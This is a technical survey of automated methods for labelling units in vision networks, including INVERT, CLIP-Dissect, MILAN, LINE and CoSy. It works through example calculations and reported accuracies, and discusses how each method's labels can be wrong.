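Suppose a unit's activations are 9 and 4 on two pictures of boats, and 5, 2 and 1 on three pictures without boats. The boat picture has the higher activation in five of the six possible boat and non-boat pairs, all except 4 against 5, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect detector scores 1, and a unit whose activations are unrelated to the concept scores about 0.5. AUC doesn't use a threshold, so it counts weak activations as well as strong ones.

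INVERT looks for the formula with the highest AUC, using a beam search like the one described above. It is faster because it combines one yes-or-no label per picture instead of a label for every pixel, and it also works for units without an activation map. However, it can't distinguish a unit that responds to boats from one that responds to the water around them.

Searching for the formula with the highest AUC tends to produce narrow labels. Suppose only 5 of 50,000 pictures match a formula, and they are among the 505 to which the unit responds most strongly. The AUC is at least 0.99, although the unit responds just as strongly to 500 pictures that don't match. Bykov and colleagues therefore require a formula to match a minimum share of the pictures. Without this minimum, the label for one ResNet18 unit was "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck", which matches 0.3% of the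 pictures and has an AUC of 0.96. With a minimum of 1%, the label became public transport or motor vehicles other than cars, and the AUC fell to 0.82.

To compare IoU and AUC, they used each score to choose a set of labels for the last layer of the Places365 ResNet18, then measured both scores for each set. This comparison bears on whether longer formulas explain more.

| Concepts in the label | Chosen by IoU: IoU | Chosen by IoU: AUC | Chosen by AUC: IoU | Chosen by AUC: AUC |
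|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.837 | 0.006 | 0.896 |
| 2 | 0.076 | 0.831 | 0.002 | 0.997 |
| 3 | 0.085 | 0.818 | 0.003 | 0.998 |

Improving a formula's IoU doesn't always improve its AUC, or the reverse. As the formulas chosen by IoU got longer, they matched the location of the strongest activations better but separated pictures slightly worse. In three other layers, the AUC of such formulas rose or fell by at most about 0.03. The formulas chosen by AUC reached nearly perfect AUC scores with hardly any overlap, probably because they match very few pictures.

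INVERT also reports a p-value, the probability that a unit unrelated to the concept would separate the pictures at least this well. This can expose a bad label that someone proposes, but a low p-value is weaker evidence for a label that the program picked as the best of thousands, since some of those would have low p-values by chance.

The output units of an ImageNet ResNet18 have known labels. INVERT found the right class for 73% of them, compared with 19% for Network Dissection, which had to use rough boxes around objects instead of their outlines. The team also used INVERT's labels to build a boathouse detector from a vision transformer. They took the units that best matched "boat", "house" and "lakeside", and used the lowest of the three activations as the score. The detector recognised boathouses in Places365 better than any of the three units alone.

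A formula can still only use concepts in the dataset, so it cannot correctly label a unit that detects something else. INVERT labelled one ResNet18 unit "African chameleon". When Bykov and colleagues added 50 pictures with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones to the dataset, the label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. The unit contributes strongly to the class "carton", so the network was partly relying on watermarks to recognise boxes.

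### Finding the best formula with certainty

Some poor formulas might result from the beam search rather than the score. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) tested this with a program that always finds the formula with the highest IoU among formulas that add concepts one at a time and use no concept more than once.

The program saves work by calculating limits on a formula's IoU without comparing any pixels. It first separates pixels with exactly one label from pixels with several. The counts for each concept determine the exact effect of OR, AND or AND NOT on pixels with one label. For pixels with several labels, the counts give only a range, because they don't show how much two concepts overlap.

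Suppose a unit is active on 100 pixels, all with several labels. Concept A covers 12 of them and 150 inactive pixels, while concept B covers 8 of them and 100 inactive pixels. "A OR B" then covers between 12 active pixels, if B's all lie within A's, and 20, if none do. By the same reasoning, it covers between 150 and 250 inactive pixels. The highest possible IoU combines the largest intersection with the smallest union:

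20 ÷ (100 + 150) = 0.08

The lowest possible IoU is 12 ÷ (100 + 250), or 0.034. If some other formula is certain to reach 0.09, the program can discard "A OR B". For a formula that still has room for more concepts, the program calculates the upper limit by assuming that the most favourable available concepts fill the remaining places. If that limit is too low, it discards the formula and every longer formula that could be built from it. The upper limit is never below the true value, so the program can't discard the best formula by mistake.

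With Broden's 1,198 concepts and up to three per formula, this search took about 96 minutes per ResNet18 unit. An ordinary beam search took 99 minutes, and a beam search guided by similar estimates took about two minutes. The program estimated IoU limits for roughly 100 million formulas per unit but calculated the exact IoU for only 47 on average.

With a beam of five, the search missed the optimal formula for 9% of labels in ResNet18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet161. The beam of ten that Mu and Andreas used may miss fewer. Where the two formulas differed, the optimal one scored only slightly higher, with an average IoU of 0.077 instead of 0.073 in ResNet18, 0.049 instead of 0.046 in AlexNet, and 0.041 instead of 0.039 in DenseNet161. A better search therefore can't do much to improve labels like the one for the red unit, which were chosen because they score well.

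In most of these cases the two formulas used different concepts, but in some they used the same concepts and had the same IoU. For one unit, the beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", and the optimal program returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". The first implies that the unit doesn't respond to ball pits in dining rooms. The dataset has no pictures of ball pits in dining rooms, so the two formulas cover exactly the same pixels. La Rosa and Gilpin prefer the second because it implies nothing about a situation that never occurs in the data. Only new pictures could show whether the unit responds to a ball pit in a dining room.

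## Labels drawn from language instead of pixel annotations

INVERT still requires someone to record which concepts each probe picture contains, though not to outline them. Two methods from 2022, MILAN and CLIP-Dissect, removed that step. They take their words from models trained to connect pictures with language, so a researcher can use any photographs as the probe dataset. To add a concept to CLIP-Dissect, a researcher only has to type its name into a list.

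Network Dissection checks units against Broden, a dataset in which people marked objects such as lamps. If a lamp unit is active outside the marked areas, the error is usually the unit's. CLIP-Dissect uses a second network, CLIP, to judge how well each picture matches the word "lamp", and CLIP's mistakes are hard to tell apart from the unit's. CLIP-Dissect also ignores where in a picture a unit responds, which Network Dissection measures for every pixel.

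### MILAN

Hernandez and colleagues built MILAN by training a captioning network on people's descriptions of the image regions that most strongly activate hidden units. The network can then describe units that nobody has described. It writes its own phrases, such as "horizontal stripes" or "purple and red objects", instead of choosing labels from a list.

A captioner that always picked the most probable phrase would tend to be vague, because a vague phrase is seldom wrong. MILAN corrects for this with weighted pointwise mutual information, or WPMI. If E is the set of a unit's top regions and d is a description, then

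WPMI(d) = log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

MILAN trains two models, one to estimate the probability of a description given a unit's regions and the other to estimate the description's probability in general. A description's score is the log of the first probability minus λ times the log of the second. Suppose "vehicles" has a probability of 0.30 for a unit's regions and 0.10 in general, while "buses" has 0.15 and 0.005. Ranking by the first probability alone would put "vehicles" ahead. With λ = 1, "buses" ranks higher, because it scores log(0.15/0.005), or 3.4, while "vehicles" scores log(0.30/0.10), or 1.1. With λ = 0.2, "vehicles" ranks higher, by −0.74 to −0.84, so a larger λ favors more specific labels.

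Oikarinen and Weng (2022) compared MILAN with Network Dissection and their own method, *CLIP-Dissect*. They found some of MILAN's descriptions very accurate, but many too general or wrong. One version of MILAN, trained on descriptions of units from ImageNet networks, gave a bus unit the broader label "vehicles". Another, trained only on units from Places365 networks, struggled with spiders when applied to an ImageNet network. Oikarinen and Weng were judging a competing method, but one would expect a captioner trained on units from scene networks to have trouble with spiders.

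### How CLIP-Dissect works

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn pictures and text into lists of numbers of the same length, called embeddings. Its developers trained the two encoders together on captioned pictures from the internet. Training raised the cosine between each picture's embedding and its own caption's embedding, and lowered the cosine between the picture's embedding and those of the other captions in the batch. As a result, CLIP can estimate how well any word fits any picture.

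CLIP-Dissect uses these estimates in place of annotations:

1. The program computes an embedding for each of N probe pictures and each of M concepts. It multiplies every picture embedding I by every text embedding T to fill a matrix P with N rows and M columns, in which P(i, j) = I(i) · T(j). A high value means that CLIP considers concept j a good fit for picture i.
2. It runs the same pictures through the network under study and records one number per picture for each unit, normally the average of the unit's activation map.
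3. It compares the unit's list of N activations with each column of P and returns the concept whose column matches best.

The default concept set is the 20,000 most common English words. The two networks never exchange information, so the method works on any architecture that produces one number per unit for each picture.

The results depend heavily on how the program compares the two lists. Plain cosine similarity performed badly, probably because it gives too much weight to the many pictures that hardly activate the unit. The best of the four measures that Oikarinen and Weng tried was a softened version of WPMI, which looks only at the unit's top 100 pictures. It needs two quantities:

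- p(t | x) is the probability CLIP gives to concept t for picture x. The program multiplies the picture's row of P by 10, takes the exponential of each entry and divides by the sum of the row.
- q(x) is the probability that picture x really belongs among the examples of the unit's concept. It falls in equal steps from 0.998 for the top picture to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for the rest.

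The fit of concept t to unit k is a product over all the pictures:

F(t, k) = Π [1 + q(x) × (p(t | x) − 1)]

The score compares this fit with the average fit of the same concept to all the units in the layer:

soft WPMI(t, k) = log F(t, k) − λ log(average of F(t, j) over all units j)

Oikarinen and Weng set λ to 1. A picture with q = 0 then contributes a factor of 1, which has no effect, and a picture with q = 1 contributes p(t | x), as in ordinary WPMI. For values in between, the factor is at least 1 − q. A hundredth picture unrelated to the concept multiplies the fit by about 0.03, whereas in ordinary WPMI it could bring the fit almost to zero. This prevents one odd picture near the bottom of the hundred from ruling out a good label by itself.

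### A case with three pictures and two concepts

Suppose the concepts are "striped" and "outdoors", and the unit responds strongly to a zebra and a striped tent but barely to a meadow. The matrix values are invented.

| Picture | P, "striped" | P, "outdoors" | p(striped) | p(outdoors) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 8 |
| Striped tent | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 |
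| Meadow | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |

With so few pictures, let q be 0.9 for a unit's top picture, 0.8 for the next and 0 for the last. The fits are

F(striped) = [1 + 0.9 × (0.4 − 1)] × [1 + 0.8 × (0.5 − 1)] × 1 = 0.46 × 0.60 = 0.276

F(outdoors) = [1 + 0.9 × (0.6 − 1)] × [1 + 0.8 × (0.5 − 1)] × 1 = 0.64 × 0.60 = 0.384

"Outdoors" fits better so far. Now suppose the layer has one other unit, which responds most to the meadow and next to the zebra. The same calculation gives it a fit of 0.099 for "striped" and 0.619 for "outdoors". The averages over the two units are 0.187 and 0.501, and the scores of the original unit are

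log(0.276 ÷ 0.187) = 0.39 for "striped"

log(0.384 ÷ 0.501) = −0.27 for "outdoors"

The unit gets the label "striped" because "outdoors" fits the other unit even better. The correction favours words that distinguish a unit from the rest of its layer, which are usually more specific. It also makes a unit's label depend on the other units in its layer. If nearly all of them responded to stripes, the correction would count against "striped" even though it was the right word.

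### Accuracy on units with known answers

Like Bykov and colleagues, Oikarinen and Weng checked their method, CLIP-Dissect, on output units, whose correct labels are known. They labeled the output units of a ResNet-50, using the 1,000 ImageNet class names as the concept set and ImageNet's validation images as the probe dataset. CLIP-Dissect gave 95.0% of the units the exact correct name, compared with 15.9% when it used cosine similarity. Accuracy fell to 70.5% when the probe images came from Broden and to 46.2% with the small photographs of CIFAR-100.

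The 95% is close to a best case because the list of candidate labels always included the right answer, the probe images showed the same classes, and training had pushed each unit towards a single label. Oikarinen and Weng also chose the settings for ordinary WPMI by testing on these same units. If they did the same for the soft version, the figure is somewhat inflated.

CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection were both tested on a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, using Broden's images and concepts. CLIP-Dissect named 58% of 267 output units correctly and Network Dissection 44%, although only Network Dissection used Broden's annotations.

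The next table compares all three methods on the ImageNet ResNet-50. The similarity column gives the cosine between a language model's embeddings of each label and the true class name, where 1 means the same text. For the prediction column, Oikarinen and Weng guessed the network's answer for a picture using only the label of the hidden unit that contributed most to that answer. The time is for labelling five layers.

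| Method | Similarity to the true class name | Answers guessed from a hidden unit's label | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 0.30 | 3.4% | over 4 hours |
| MILAN | 0.28 | 2.3% | 56 minutes |
| CLIP-Dissect, 20,000 words | 0.53 | 10.3% | 4 minutes |

Part of the difference in similarity comes from vocabulary, since Broden lacks most of ImageNet's class names. When CLIP-Dissect could choose only from Broden's concepts, its similarity fell to 0.42, about midway between the two figures. MILAN is also at a disadvantage because it describes what regions look like, and "brown animals with long ears" would describe a hare unit well but match "hare" poorly. The guesses from hidden labels are the more interesting result, because the method is meant for hidden units. Their accuracy of a tenth is low, but random guessing among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time, and the most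 important unit often represents something other than the class.

CLIP-Dissect can identify a concept that none of the probe pictures shows. Using pictures from CIFAR-100, which contains no dogs or birds, it named the right breed for 46 of 118 dog units and the right species for 22 of 59 bird units. It identified a unit for the little blue heron from pictures of things like dolphins and dinosaurs. CLIP evidently gives such pictures a slightly higher match with "heron" than other pictures, and the unit responds in a similar pattern. Network Dissection cannot do this, because the IoU with an absent concept is zero. However, a person cannot check such a label by looking at the top-activating images.

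### What people thought of the hidden labels

Oikarinen and Weng ran two studies of hidden units, covering five layers each in a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50. In the smaller study, two evaluators looked at the ten images that most activated each of 500 randomly chosen units and judged whether the unit's label matched. "Yes" counted as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0. The average was 0.655, and layer averages ranged from 0.41 in a middle layer of the ResNet-18 to 0.815 in the earliest layer of the ResNet-50. The paper treats 0.655 as the share of units with good labels, which is generous because the average includes half-points for "maybe".

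Mechanical Turk workers later rated the labels for up to 200 units per layer on a five-point scale, with three raters for each unit. The labels averaged 3.57, between "neutral" and "agree". Randomly chosen words averaged 2.61, so raters gave some credit even to unrelated labels. The actual labels scored clearly higher, but by less than one point. The earliest and latest layers again scored higher than the middle ones.

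In both studies, people saw only ten top images per unit. When Oikarinen and Weng sampled images at random from the top 0.1% of a unit's responses, the labels still matched well. In the top 1% and 5%, many images were only loosely related to the label, except for simple concepts such as colours. La Rosa and colleagues found the same weakness in labels based on IoU, so it doesn't come from replacing pixel annotations with language.

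Drawing labels from language does cause some mistakes. CLIP-Dissect labelled one early unit "zebra" when it probably detects stripes, and another "underwater" when "blue" would be closer, a mistake also made by the people who described that unit for MILAN. Several early units got the label "snorkeling", where MILAN produced phrases like "green and blue objects". A unit for white backgrounds got a label that didn't mention the background. CLIP learned from captions, and people who caption a picture of a zebra seldom mention that it is striped. Averaging the activation map makes the problem worse because it discards the information about whether the unit responded to the animal or to the grass behind it.

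### Concepts across the layers of vision transformers

Because CLIP-Dissect needs no activation maps, it can label transformers as easily as convolutional networks. *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) uses it to test whether transformers build up from simple concepts to complex ones. Convolutional networks largely have to, since their early units respond only to small patches of the image, but attention could in principle let a transformer detect objects in its first layer.

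They labelled the 768 output units of each of the 12 layers in four transformers with the same architecture but different training:

- a supervised transformer, trained on the labels of ImageNet-21k, a larger edition of ImageNet;
- DINOv2, trained on 142 million pictures without labels;
- MAE, trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures;
- CLIP's own image encoder, trained on pictures with captions.

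They also labelled five layers of a ResNet-50. The probe dataset combined ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with Broden's 63,305, and the concept set was the usual 20,000 words.

Not every unit has a meaningful label, so Dorszewski and colleagues needed a cut-off. Oikarinen and Weng had suggested a soft WPMI of 0.16, because the labels above it averaged 0.75 in their smaller study. But the scores also depend on the pictures and words used, so Dorszewski and colleagues instead kept the units that scored above the mean of their own layer. This cut-off depends on how a layer's scores are spread around their mean, not on their general level. For example, if four units score 0.10, 0.12, 0.14 and 0.24, the mean is 0.15 and one unit passes. If every score were 0.10 higher, the mean would be 0.25 and one unit would still pass. They kept between 309 and 331 units per layer on average, depending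 on the transformer, or a little over 40%.

This makes the concept counts easier to compare, since more labelled units tend to produce more distinct labels. It also means the number of labelled units can't show whether one layer or network is more interpretable than another. In the example, a unit with a score of 0.24 passes in one layer and fails in the next. DINOv2 had higher scores than the other transformers, with an average cut-off of 0.21 against 0.17, so a fixed cut-off would have given it more concepts. In the ResNet-50, the number of labelled units still rose from 32 to 893 as the layers widened from 64 to 2,048 units.

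The labelled units in the transformers had fewer than 100 different labels in the early layers and about twice as many in the late layers. Early units often shared a label. For example, 19 units in the supervised transformer's first layer were labelled "green". In the late layers, most labels occurred once or twice. The supervised transformer had the most concepts and MAE the fewest. Instead of rising steadily, the number in DINOv2 fell slightly over the early layers and jumped in the last.

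The kinds of concept also changed with depth. Colours were the largest category in the first layer of all four networks and had almost disappeared by the last. Textures and materials were common in the early and middle layers, especially in MAE, where they made up almost half of the labelled units in the middle. Objects, animals and plants were the main categories in the late layers. About a quarter of CLIP's late units had labels for activities such as cooking or golf, perhaps because captions often mention what people are doing. The ResNet-50 followed the same order, with more textures in its middle layers.

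The rise in the count is partly due to the vocabulary. Of the 1,450 words used as labels across the study, only 45 are colours, while 449 are objects and machines. A layer of colour units will therefore have few different labels even if its units distinguish many shades, just as Broden's 47 textures limited the counts for self-supervised networks.

The order from colours to objects is better supported. When CLIP-Dissect mislabels a unit, it usually gives a simple unit the name of an object, as with "zebra". This would make early layers look more complex than they are, yet colours still dominated there. Dorszewski and colleagues also ran a check without the labels, using a network trained on human ratings to estimate the visual complexity of each unit's five top-activating images. Complexity rose with depth in three of the transformers, while in DINOv2 it peaked in the middle layers and rose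 again only at the end.

These are differences between the layers of trained networks. A network that detects colours in its first layer and animals in its last may have learned to detect them in either order, or at the same time.

### The effect of fine-tuning

Dorszewski and colleagues made one comparison over training, labelling the units before and after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned three of the transformers (all but MAE) and the ResNet-50 on two tasks: telling apart 200 species of birds and sorting microscope pictures of blood cells into eight types.

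On average, the late layers of the transformers had fewer different concepts after fine-tuning. For blood cells, the share of units labelled with colours and textures rose, while the shares for objects, activities and living things fell. This makes sense, since blood cells differ mainly in colour and shape. For birds, the share for colours also rose, but the share for the category that includes birds grew only slightly. Nearly all of that growth was in CLIP. DINOv2 and the supervised transformer hardly changed, and they were more accurate on the birds, at 87% and 84% against CLIP's 80%. Dorszewski and colleagues suggest that these two models could already distinguish animals well and had less to learn.

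They describe the missing concepts as forgotten, which is probably true of some of them. But the probe pictures were everyday photographs and the concept set was common English words, so a unit that had learned to respond to the shape of a cell nucleus would have had no suitable picture or word. It might have been given a colour label or left out of the count. The results show more clearly which everyday concepts the networks lost than what they learned instead.

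### Revising a label over several rounds

CLIP-Dissect scores every word on its list once and returns the best. *LINE*, released in April 2026 and since revised, treats a label as a guess to improve. It starts with a scoreboard of ten ImageNet class names, five to which the unit responds strongly and five chosen at random. In each round:

1. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the scoreboard and proposes a new concept.
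2. An image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, makes five pictures of it.
3. The program runs the pictures through the network and takes the unit's average activation as the concept's score.
4. The concept joins the scoreboard with its score.

After ten rounds, the language model also summarizes the three best concepts, and the program scores this summary in the same way. The label is whichever concept or summary scores highest.

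For one unit in a ResNet50 trained on Places365, the scoreboard began with "pool table" at 0.88, "dumbbell" at 0.72 and "barbell" at 0.62. The model's first two proposals, "parallel bars" and "flat surface", scored only 0.35 and 0.11. In the third round it proposed "weightlifting", which scored 1.46 and became the final label. The remaining rounds tried variations such as "iron", "heavy bar" and "weight bar", none of which scored above 0.72. The summary, "table-based exercise", scored 0.66. The search improved on the starting labels, but it then stayed with weights and never returned to pool tables. If the unit responds to both for unrelated reasons, the final label covers only one of them, although both appear on the scoreboard.

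On average, the language model proposed the winning label for a quarter of the units. *LINE* measures the benefit in two ways. The first, CoSy, compares a unit's activations on generated pictures of its label with its activations on ordinary photographs. The second is the correlation between the unit's activations on real photographs and another vision-language model's estimate of how well the label fits each photograph. The table gives averages over six networks, with 100 late-layer units from each.

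| Labels | AUC on generated pictures | Correlation on real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| INVERT | 0.82 | 0.024 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 0.024 |
| Best name on LINE's starting scoreboard | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| LINE after all rounds | 0.95 | 0.047 |
| LINE with a different image generator | 0.93 | 0.046 |

LINE had more than half of its lead over CLIP-Dissect before the language model proposed any names. INVERT chose from the same ImageNet names and did no better than CLIP-Dissect, so the vocabulary can't be the main reason for this early lead. The lead probably comes from LINE choosing the name whose generated pictures activate the unit most, which is nearly what the AUC test measures. LINE and the test also use the same image generator, and LINE's AUC fell slightly when it used a different one.

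The revisions raised the AUC by 0.05 but barely raised the correlation on real photographs. They seem to make the labels better at describing what activates a unit most strongly, but little better at describing its other responses. All the correlations are very low, so even the best labels predict little about a unit's activation on a typical photograph.

### Adding pictures that fail to activate the unit

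A unit's top-activating images often have more than one thing in common. If a unit detects cartons and many of the cartons in its top images have cats in them, a method that looks only at those images may label the unit "cat". *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, April 2026) addresses this by adding similar images that activate the unit only weakly. For each of the unit's 30 top images, the method finds the image with the most similar CLIP embedding among those whose activation is below the unit's average. For a cat in a carton, this might be a cat on a sofa.

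They then remove from the embedding of each top image, a, the part it shares with its contrasting image, b. With both embeddings scaled to length 1, the new embedding is

v = a − γ (a · b) b

where γ sets the strength of the subtraction, from 0 for none to 1 for complete removal. Suppose embeddings had only two coordinates, for carton and cat. A cat in a carton might be (0.6, 0.8) and a cat on a sofa (0, 1). The product a · b is 0.8. With γ = 0 the top image matches "cat" better than "carton", by 0.8 to 0.6. With γ = 0.5 the embedding becomes (0.6, 0.4) and "carton" wins. With γ = 1 it becomes (0.6, 0), and nothing of the cat is left. The program adds up the 30 results, giving more weight to images with higher activations, and chooses the label whose text embedding matches the sum best.

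The contrasting images can also help produce candidate labels. Bouanani and colleagues showed a vision-language model a feature's top images and the contrasting images, and asked for concepts present in one set and absent from the other. With three labels for each of 200 autoencoder features, this gave 529 different labels on average, compared with 390 when they showed the model only the top images.

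They tested the method on units from two ResNets and features from two sparse autoencoders, 200 of each. Their main measure was the average activation on generated pictures of the label, as a percentage of the highest activation on any probe picture. Averaged over the four groups, CLIP-Dissect reached 38.5% with ImageNet-21k's class names as candidates, and the new method reached 40.9%. Adding the candidates from contrasting images raised these to 42.5% and 45.0%, so the better candidates helped more than the better selection method. On the correlation with real photographs, the new method beat CLIP-Dissect by only about half a percentage point. Linear Explanations, which fits a label to the unit's whole range of activations, did better than both.

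The subtraction improved the label for one autoencoder feature and worsened it for another. Nearly all the top images of the first feature contained spiders, and other methods labelled it "spider" or "garden spider". The contrasting images showed spiders and insects without webs, so the label became "spider web", which activated the feature much more strongly. For the second feature, the older methods gave the correct label, "elephant". The contrasting images showed other animals in the same habitat, so the subtraction removed most of the animal component and the label became "elephant tree", a plant. With γ = 0.5, the label was "African elephant".

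The same thing happened on a larger scale with close-up photographs of skin, where the top images and their contrasting images had an average cosine of 0.96. For two embeddings of length 1 with that cosine, complete subtraction (γ = 1) leaves a remainder of length √(1 − 0.96²), or 0.28, which may be mostly incidental detail. With the dataset's eight diagnoses as candidate labels, the correlation was 12% at γ = 1, well below CLIP-Dissect's 21%. With γ = 0.5 and candidates from contrasting images, the method reached 25%, the best result in that experiment. No single value of γ suits every dataset, and Bouanani and colleagues leave open how to choose it.

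### Errors that come from the labelling model

A labelling mistake in Broden affects only the mislabelled pictures, but a systematic error in CLIP affects every unit whose label depends on it, and more pictures or a longer word list won't remove it. For example, the elephant tree has little to do with elephants, but the word "elephant" in its name was apparently enough to place its text embedding near the pictures.

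Contrastive Semantic Projection depends on CLIP at each step, to find the contrasting pictures, represent them and match the result with a label. If CLIP can't distinguish two textures, the contrasting picture may contain the texture the unit detects, and the subtraction will remove it. LINE doesn't use CLIP to score its labels, but it needs a generator that can draw each concept. The generator produced no usable pictures of "weighted axis", so LINE couldn't properly test that label. For another unit, LINE chose "graduation attire", but pictures of such clothes activated the unit relatively weakly. LINE's developers think the search missed what the unit detects, partly because the ImageNet names on the starting list were unrelated to it. They expect more trouble with medical and satellite pictures, for which good generators may not exist.

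When two methods rely on the same model, they can share its errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence. If CLIP-Dissect and Contrastive Semantic Projection both label a unit "snorkeling", the cause may be a single CLIP error. Agreement with Network Dissection would be stronger evidence because its labels come from people. The transformer study has a related weakness, since CLIP was both one of the four networks studied and the source of all the labels. But CLIP's units didn't get unusually high scores, so this overlap doesn't seem to have helped it much.

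Researchers now use CLIP-Dissect to compare checkpoints as well as layers. These comparisons are safer than single labels in one respect, because a constant error cancels out if the labelling model stays the same. But CLIP-Dissect's errors are not constant, since it has more difficulty with stripes and backgrounds than with dogs. If a unit's label changes from "zebra" to "stripes" between two checkpoints, the unit may have changed, or a few new pictures among its top 100 may have been enough for CLIP to give a more accurate label.

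## Testing whether a label is right

When a unit's label changes from "zebra" to "stripes", someone has to check which word fits better. A label can be wrong in two ways. It is too specific if the unit also responds to things the label doesn't cover, as when a unit labeled "terrier" responds to every kind of dog. It is too generic if it covers things the unit doesn't respond to, as when a unit labeled "dog" responds only to terriers. Some labels have both faults. For example, if a unit that responds to cartons is labeled "cat", the label leaves out cartons without cats and includes cats on sofas.

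Top-activating images don't reveal when a label is too generic. Suppose a probe dataset has 50,000 photographs, of which 20,000 show animals, 5,000 show dogs and 1,000 show terriers, and a unit is active on exactly the terrier photographs. The table compares three labels for this unit, with IoU calculated by photograph instead of by pixel.

| Label | Top 15 photographs that fit | Share of labelled photographs that activate the unit | IoU |
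|---|---|---|---|
| terrier | 15 | 100% | 1.00 |
| dog | 15 | 20% | 0.20 |
| animal | 15 | 5% | 0.05 |

A person who sees only the top 15 photographs has no reason to reject any of these labels. The photographs of poodles and spaniels that count against "dog" are far down the ranking. The raters who judged Network Dissection's labels in 2017 saw only top images, so they could not have caught this error.

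A unit's top images can show that a label is too specific only if they include things the label leaves out. If a unit responds to all dogs but most strongly to terriers, its top 15 images may all show terriers, and the label "terrier" will look right.

### Testing a label on generated pictures

One way to catch a label that is too generic is to start from the label and find out whether pictures of it activate the unit. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, automated this with an image generator, so that the test works for any phrase and not only for concepts in an annotated dataset:

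1. The generator, usually Stable Diffusion XL, makes 50 pictures of the label from a prompt such as "realistic photo of a close up of" followed by the label.
2. The program runs these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs through the network and records the unit's average activation on each.
3. It compares the two sets of activations using two scores.

One score is the AUC for telling the generated pictures from the control photographs by their activations. The other is the mean activation difference, or MAD:

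MAD = (mean on generated pictures − mean on control photographs) ÷ standard deviation on control photographs

If a unit averages 1.2 on the generated pictures and 0.4 on the control photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the MAD is 4. The MAD can keep rising after the AUC reaches its maximum of 1.

Kopf and colleagues checked the scores on output units from four ImageNet networks. The correct class names had average AUCs of 0.98 or 0.99, and randomly chosen names had 0.44 to 0.49, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. The researchers then compared three labelling methods on 50 units from a late layer of each of six networks. The table shows their results averaged over the networks.

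| Method | AUC | MAD |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.89 | 3.5 |
| INVERT, one concept per label | 0.88 | 3.0 |
| MILAN | 0.56 | 0.4 |

INVERT had the highest AUC in four of the six networks, but its average AUC was slightly lower than CLIP-Dissect's, mainly because it scored 0.73 on one self-supervised transformer where CLIP-Dissect scored 0.95. CLIP-Dissect had the highest MAD in five of the networks. The AUC may favour INVERT, which chooses its labels by their AUC on real photographs.

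MILAN did little better than chance, partly because of the test itself. MILAN often produces labels such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", which are hard for a generator to draw. Kopf and colleagues argue that this difficulty is also a flaw in the labels, because a good label should be understandable to people. That is a fair criticism of "similar patterns", but "white areas" is easy to understand and would be the right label for a unit that detects white backgrounds.

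The generator may also explain why CoSy scores in a ResNet18 were generally lower in the early layers, where units tend to respond to colours and textures. When people rated CLIP-Dissect's labels in Oikarinen and Weng's studies, the early layers did better than the middle ones. Those raters saw only top-activating images and could have missed bad labels, so the disagreement doesn't show which result is right, but it is a reason not to treat a low CoSy score in an early layer as proof of a bad label.

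The wording of the prompt matters too. For ImageNet classes, pictures from close-up prompts had an average CLIP similarity of 0.72 to real photographs of the same class, compared with 0.64 for prompts that asked for a painting. For scenes, the plain prompt "photo of" worked best. A labelling method can also gain an advantage by using the same generator as the test, as *LINE* does.

Scores from different papers are not directly comparable. Kopf and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.93 for INVERT on the last hidden layer of an ImageNet ResNet18, while *LINE* reports 0.85 for INVERT on the same layer. The two papers drew different random units, but the gap is nearly four times its standard error, too large for the draw alone to explain, so they must also have run the test differently.

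A more basic weakness of CoSy is that it seldom penalises a label for being too specific. If a unit responds to all dogs and its label is "terrier", the generated terriers will activate it strongly. Poodles in the control set will activate it just as strongly, but they will be such a small share of the control photographs that they hardly affect either score.

### Removing and adding concept labels

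*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* describes this weakness precisely, and finds that many other measures share it or have the opposite one. It shows that the measures in 19 earlier studies all compare two lists with one entry per image. List *a* contains the unit's activations. List *c* contains a 1 for each image that shows the concept and a 0 for each that doesn't, or a probability in between.

The studies differ in how they compare the lists, which images they use, whether each entry represents a whole image or a single pixel, and where the values in *c* come from. In Network Dissection, annotators provide these values. CoSy sets *c* to 1 for each generated picture and 0 for each control photograph, even if the photograph shows the concept.

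This common form makes it possible to test the measures themselves. The tests start from a correct list *c* and damage it in two ways:

- The missing labels test changes a random half of the 1s to 0s, which imitates a label that is too specific.
- The extra labels test changes random 0s to 1s until there are twice as many 1s, which imitates a label that is too generic.

A reliable measure should give the damaged list a lower score than the correct one. In the paper, a measure passes if its score falls by more than 0.001 for more than 90% of units in both tests.

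An invented case shows how the AUC can fail. Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 on the 50 photographs of lighthouses in a set of 50,000, and 0 on all the others. With the correct list, the AUC is 1. Now remove half of the labels, as if the label were "striped lighthouse". This leaves 25 labelled photographs and 49,975 unlabelled ones. Each labelled photograph has a higher activation than 49,950 of the unlabelled ones and ties with the 25 other lighthouses. If a tie counts as half,

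AUC = (49,950 + 12.5) ÷ 49,975 = 0.99975

The label now omits half of what the unit detects, but the AUC falls by only 0.00025. The IoU falls from 1 to 0.5, and the correlation between the two lists falls from 1 to 0.71.

The AUC barely changes because lighthouses are rare. Nearly all the comparisons are with photographs that have no lighthouse and don't activate the unit, and these comparisons are correct with either label. If the unit were active on half of all the photographs, removing half the labels would lower the AUC to 0.83. Rare concepts are the main reason that measures fail these tests, and most hidden units with a clear concept respond to something rare.

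The next table gives the share of real units for which each score fell, averaged over several vision and language networks.

| Measure | Labels missing | Labels added | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of active images that fit the label | 98.7% | 0.0% | no |
| Share of labelled images that activate the unit | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |
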